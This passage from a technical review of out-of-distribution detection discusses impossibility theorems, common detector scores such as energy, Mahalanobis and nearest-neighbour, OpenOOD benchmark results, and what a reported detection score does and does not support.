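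The proof of the lower bound uses training data in which every label is 1. If the learner accepts, its classifier must output 1 on nearly all test inputs. The classifier must also disagree with every other rule in H on Q no more often than that rule outputs 0 on P, up to ε. So when the learner accepts, no rule in H outputs 0 noticeably more often on Q than on P, and because H contains the opposite of each rule, none outputs 0 noticeably less often either. The learner is therefore testing whether any rule in H distinguishes P from Q, which takes many inputs when H is rich, even though the labels are trivial to learn.

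## What the theorems say about detectors in use

Most detectors in use start from a classifier already trained to tell the known classes apart. They compute a score for each test input from the classifier's internal values and flag the inputs with the lowest scores. The developer usually has no outliers to learn from, so each score depends on an assumption about the values outliers will produce in the classifier.

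### Four common scores

A network turns an input x into a list of numbers called features, h(x), and uses them to compute one output fₖ(x) for each known class k. In the table, μₖ is the average feature vector of class k, and V is the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages.

| Score | Formula | Assumption about outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | max over k of exp(fₖ)/Σ exp(fⱼ) | The classifier cannot decide between classes |
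| Energy | log Σ exp(fₖ) | No class has a high output |
| Mahalanobis | −min over k of (h − μₖ)ᵀV⁻¹(h − μₖ) | Features lie far from every class average |
| k-nearest neighbours | −distance from h to its k-th nearest training input | Features lie where training inputs are sparse |

The highest class probability depends only on the differences between outputs. With three classes, the outputs (8, 2, 1) and (3, −3, −4) both give a highest probability of 0.997, but their energy scores are 8.0 and 3.0. The energy score can therefore flag an input that matches every class weakly, even if one class is clearly the best match.

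The Mahalanobis score amounts to a log-density if each class has a normal distribution in feature space with the same covariance. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another. A point 5 units from the class average has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25 if it lies in the narrow direction, but 0.25 if it lies in the wide one. The score works best when outliers differ from ID inputs in directions where ID inputs hardly vary. A newer variant, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to length 1.

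The nearest-neighbour score assumes no particular shape for the classes. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) analyses it assuming that the density of outliers is constant where the ID density is below some threshold and zero elsewhere. This assumption is close to the one behind density level sets, but applied to features instead of pixels.

### Guarantees for these scores

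The nearest-neighbour detector comes closest to having a guarantee. As in the far-outlier theorems, suppose the ID support is bounded and every outlier lies more than τ from it. Then a detector that flags any input whose k-th nearest training input is more than τ away catches every outlier.

To bound the false alarms, divide the support into M cells of diameter at most τ, and consider n training inputs together with one new ID input. The detector can flag the new input only if its cell contains at most k of these n + 1 inputs. Cells with so few inputs contain at most kM inputs in total, and each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the new one. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most

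kM/(n + 1)

on average. It tends to zero if k/n does, at the same rate for every ID distribution on that support. With M = 9 and k = 5, about 4,500 training inputs are enough for 1%. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also proves that false alarms vanish as k/n tends to zero.

Users rarely know τ and instead set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of ID inputs. If the sample is large enough that fewer than 5% of ID inputs have their k-th neighbour more than τ away, this threshold is at most τ and the detector still catches every outlier. But without knowing τ, the user cannot tell whether the sample is large enough.

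In practice, detectors measure these distances between features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) recommends scaling feature vectors to length 1, which puts them on a sphere, so the space is bounded. But scaling does not ensure a gap between ID inputs and outliers. If the network gives some dogs the same features as cats, there is no gap in feature space, no matter how different the photographs are.

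Fang and colleagues prove that when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data have disjoint supports, detection with fully connected networks is learnable under risk and AUC if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a CIFAR image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each. But that allows about 10^7398 different images, and in the worst case the training set would have to contain a large share of them.

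Fang and colleagues describe their results as theoretical support for the highest class probability and the energy score. This support is limited because learnability means only that some algorithm can find suitable network weights, not that ordinary classifier training does. Their earlier theorem also rules out learnability for these detectors if the domain space contains any overlap. The Mahalanobis score assumes normal distributions, which have positive density everywhere, so its own model implies overlap.

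### Results for near and far outliers

Researchers often compare detectors on OpenOOD, a set of benchmarks that pairs each ID dataset with near and far outliers. For CIFAR-100, the near outliers come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones are images of digits, house numbers, textures and places. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, the near outliers come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far ones come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

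The table shows results from three papers. The figures for the highest class probability are averages from *AOE* (2026). *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector based on a vision-language model, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on EVA02-L, a large pretrained network, and reported the best score for each collection, which makes its figures somewhat optimistic. The last column is the share of outliers missed at a 5% false-alarm rate.

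| ID data | Detector | Outliers | AUC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Highest class probability | Near | 0.880 | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest class probability | Far | 0.907 | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Highest class probability | Near | 0.803 | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Highest class probability | Far | 0.778 | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision-language model | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.842 | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision-language model | MNIST (far) | 1.000 | 0.01% |
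| ImageNet | Vision-language model | NINCO (near) | 0.842 | 61% |
| ImageNet | Vision-language model | Textures (far) | 0.967 | 18% |
| ImageNet | Best score on EVA02-L | SSB-hard (near) | 0.927 | 33% |
| ImageNet | Best score on EVA02-L | NINCO (near) | 0.967 | 17% |
| ImageNet | Best score on EVA02-L | Textures (far) | 0.941 | 21% |
| ImageNet | Best score on EVA02-L | OpenImage-O (far) | 0.988 | 6% |

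Far outliers are usually easier to detect than near ones, but not always. On CIFAR-100, the highest class probability does slightly worse on far outliers than on near ones, and EVA02-L misses more textures (far) than NINCO images (near). *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenOOD divides the CIFAR outliers by content but the ImageNet outliers by how hard they are to detect. The greater difficulty of near outliers on ImageNet therefore follows at least partly from how they were labelled.

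Rozumnyi and colleagues found much harder outliers in ImageNet's validation set. They started with images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept the 655 that showed something identifiable outside those classes. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a fish called a Denison barb. Even the best score on EVA02-L missed 65% of these images.

These images are hard partly because they were chosen from images that had received a wrong label during ImageNet's construction. They also come from the same process as the ID data, and the training set probably contains similar mistakes. They are therefore ID inputs under the theorems' definition, and a perfect detector of changes in distribution would accept them. They count as outliers only because none of the 1,000 class names describes them.

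### Rankings that depend on the classifier

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Tiny ImageNet. They used a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer. They sorted the outlier collections into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a vision-language model. The table lists the scores that were most often among the best.

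| Outliers | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy; largest output | No consistent winner |
| Mid | Energy; similarity to class weights (CTM); distance to the decision boundary (fDBD) | Error in reconstructing the features (kernel PCA) |
| Far | CTM; fDBD; energy combined with nearest neighbours (NNGuide) | Features outside the main ID directions (Residual, ViM); an output-based score (pNML) |

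Which score works best also depends on the training method and the ID dataset. When VGG-13 was trained with an extra option to abstain, the Mahalanobis score became one of the best for far outliers. Mahalanobis++ was rarely among the best scores on the four smaller datasets, but in tests with 47 ImageNet models it was the best in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the original Mahalanobis score.

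Even with the same ID data, which of two detectors performs better can depend on the outliers. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, reports that ViM missed 45% of near outliers and a detector called ATS missed 66%. On the most extreme outliers, ViM missed 16% and ATS missed 0.8%. By comparison, Park and colleagues report that their new score improves the average AUC by 1.63%, so the choice of outliers can affect measured performance far more than the latest improvement in method.

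Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would work for a new classifier. Their predictor used only the geometry of the ID features, such as how tightly each class clusters. After training on results from VGG-13, it selected about eight of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18 classifier. The best score on each shortlist had, on average, 55–80% less excess error than the strongest fixed score.

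This comparison favours the shortlist, because a user without outliers cannot tell which of the eight scores is best. Compared with random shortlists of the same length, the reduction was 36% for near and mid outliers and 65% for far ones. On the ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones. Feature geometry is therefore somewhat informative, but so far only for closely related networks.

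### Uncertainty, distance and the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that such failures have a common cause. A classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between the known classes, and feature distance measures how unusual the network's representation of an input is. Neither measures the probability that the input came from another distribution. For example, learning to tell cats from trucks doesn't require a network to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs.

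In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of only 0.537 for detecting dogs. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with high confidence.

A second group of experiments used ImageNet features that did contain useful information. When the researchers used the outliers to choose the most informative directions in feature space, the AUC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one outlier collection worsened detection on others. As the theorems would suggest, the researchers could not tell from ID data alone which directions to use.

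Uncertainty scores fail when a classifier is uncertain about ID inputs or confident about OOD ones. ID photographs from ImageNet that show several known objects make the classifier uncertain, and uncertainty scores separated them from real outliers with an AUC of only about 0.6. The classifier was as confident about striped textures as about ID images, so the same scores detected those textures no better than chance.

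The paper also tests a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. At a 5% false-alarm rate, uncertainty scores missed at least 95% of examples from a dataset based on image captions. This is weaker evidence of a practical failure, because the task is the same and the model may still label these examples correctly. A PQ learner is designed to avoid errors, so it would not need to abstain on inputs it can label correctly.

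A user has to decide which changes in the data matter before a detector can be right or wrong about them. Some evaluations take this into account. For example, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses a "full-spectrum" test in which detectors should accept blurred photographs and drawings of known classes but flag new classes.

Outlier exposure can make a classifier less accurate when images change in ways that don't affect their class. Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without auxiliary outliers, then tested both versions on corrupted images of the known classes and on images of those classes from other sources. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by over 10%, though it improved detection of most new classes other than handwritten digits. It also noticeably reduced in-distribution accuracy, whereas Hendrycks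 and colleagues had found a negligible effect. The experiment used one network and one auxiliary dataset, so the drop in accuracy may differ with others.

The paper appears to have drawn no published reply, but there are two objections to its proposed remedy, which is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the outlier density, which ID data do not determine. The paper notes that adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble future outliers. The main obstacle is therefore missing information about outliers, which a different score cannot supply. A score can also be useful without measuring the right probability if it ranks the outliers a user will meet below ID inputs.

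### Why detectors do better than the worst case

Benchmark outliers can be easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to novelty. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) trained detectors on in-distribution features and half of an outlier collection, then tested them on the other half. For comparison, they trained detectors on the other outlier collections and tested them on the same images.

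| ID data | No training on outliers | Trained on the same collection | Trained on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The figures are average AUCs for a linear detector. On ImageNet, about three quarters of the gain from training disappears when the outliers come from a new collection. On CIFAR-100, the trained detector does worse on a new collection than a simple score that uses no outliers.

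Lee and Kang traced much of the loss to information about individual classes. They gave one detector the distances from an input to each named class, and another the same distances sorted by size. On ImageNet, changing the outlier collection lowered the first detector's AUC by 8.3 percentage points and the second's by 3.1. A detector given the distance to each named class can learn that a particular outlier collection tends to resemble certain classes, but this doesn't help it with a different collection.

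Most published scores do not learn this much from outliers. When Lee and Kang used OpenOOD's validation outliers to choose only one constant, the score performed no worse on new collections. Easy transfer within a collection therefore cannot explain the success of simple scores. The experiment does not measure the effect of researchers using the same few benchmarks to choose which methods to develop and publish.

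Another reason is that benchmarks report averages, while the theorems concern the worst domain in a space. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that the best score for EVA02-L misses between 1.2% and 48.2% of outliers on 11 standard collections. The average is about 23%, far below the 65% it misses on their own collection. Some of the 11 collections also contain ImageNet classes by mistake, which inflates their miss rates, so the real difference may be larger.

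Pretraining probably contributes the most knowledge about outliers. A network trained on millions of varied images learns to recognise many things outside the known classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, some networks are pretrained on ImageNet-21K before they are trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and one of the outlier collections consists of other images from ImageNet-21K. This pretraining sharply improves detection but hardly changes ID accuracy.

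Rozumnyi and colleagues measured the value of such knowledge with eight vision-language models. Their detector compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and flags the image if the other names account for too much of the total match. They changed only the list and kept the models and images the same.

| Other names given to the detector | Average share of outliers missed |
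|---|---|
| None (best output-based score) | 77.8% |
| General dictionary | 74.6% |
| Similar classes suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| Correct names of the outliers | 13.8% |

When given the right names for the outliers, these models could recognise most of them, so their features contained the information needed for detection. But a user rarely knows the names in advance. The impossibility theorems still apply, as they do to outlier exposure, and pretraining helps only to the extent that future outliers resemble something in the pretraining data.

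Larger networks reduce the problem but don't remove it. On ImageNet-OOD, a detector based on the highest class probability missed 83% of outliers with a ResNet-18 and 56% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large pretrained model. A linear classifier trained directly on that model's ID and outlier features still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC. The researchers call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear detector might reduce it.

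### The case against worst-case theorems

A practitioner could fairly object that real outliers do not all fall on one point inside a tiny gap, and that an overlap too small to matter in use can still make a problem count as unlearnable. The theorems do not predict miss rates and cannot be used to choose between the energy and Mahalanobis scores for a given network.

The theorems are more useful for ruling out remedies, such as collecting more ID data to find out which outliers will occur. The experiments on feature directions show that ID data don't reveal this for ordinary photographs either, even without artificial gaps. Worst cases also matter when someone chooses inputs to evade a detector, or when missing a single kind of outlier would be very harmful.

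One could instead assume a probability distribution over possible outlier distributions and guarantee good performance on average. This would be closer to how people use benchmarks, but the guarantee would depend on the assumed distribution. Estimating that distribution would require many kinds of outlier, and benchmarks have only a few.

### What a reported score supports

Suppose a detector misses 17% of the 5,879 images in NINCO. Sampling error alone is about one percentage point, so a user can expect a similar miss rate on new images from the same source, with the same network and threshold. Testing more NINCO images would make this estimate more precise but would not measure the miss rate on images from other sources.

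The number of outlier collections in a benchmark matters more than the number of images for predicting how a detector will perform on a new source of outliers. OpenOOD has five collections for ImageNet. If the user's outliers came from a sixth source chosen at random from the same population, the chance that it would be harder than all five would be 1/6, ignoring ties. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 collections. This calculation is optimistic because researchers choose collections for convenience or difficulty, and the outliers a deployed system encounters do not come from the population of published datasets.

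A high benchmark score is a good reason to try a detector, and a calibrated threshold can control its false alarms on in-distribution inputs. But the score does not support a numerical claim about how well the detector will catch outliers of an unknown kind. A user who can name a likely kind can learn more by testing the detector on a small sample of it. If a fixed detector catches all 59 examples chosen at random from that kind, its miss rate for the kind as a whole is below 5% with 95% confidence.
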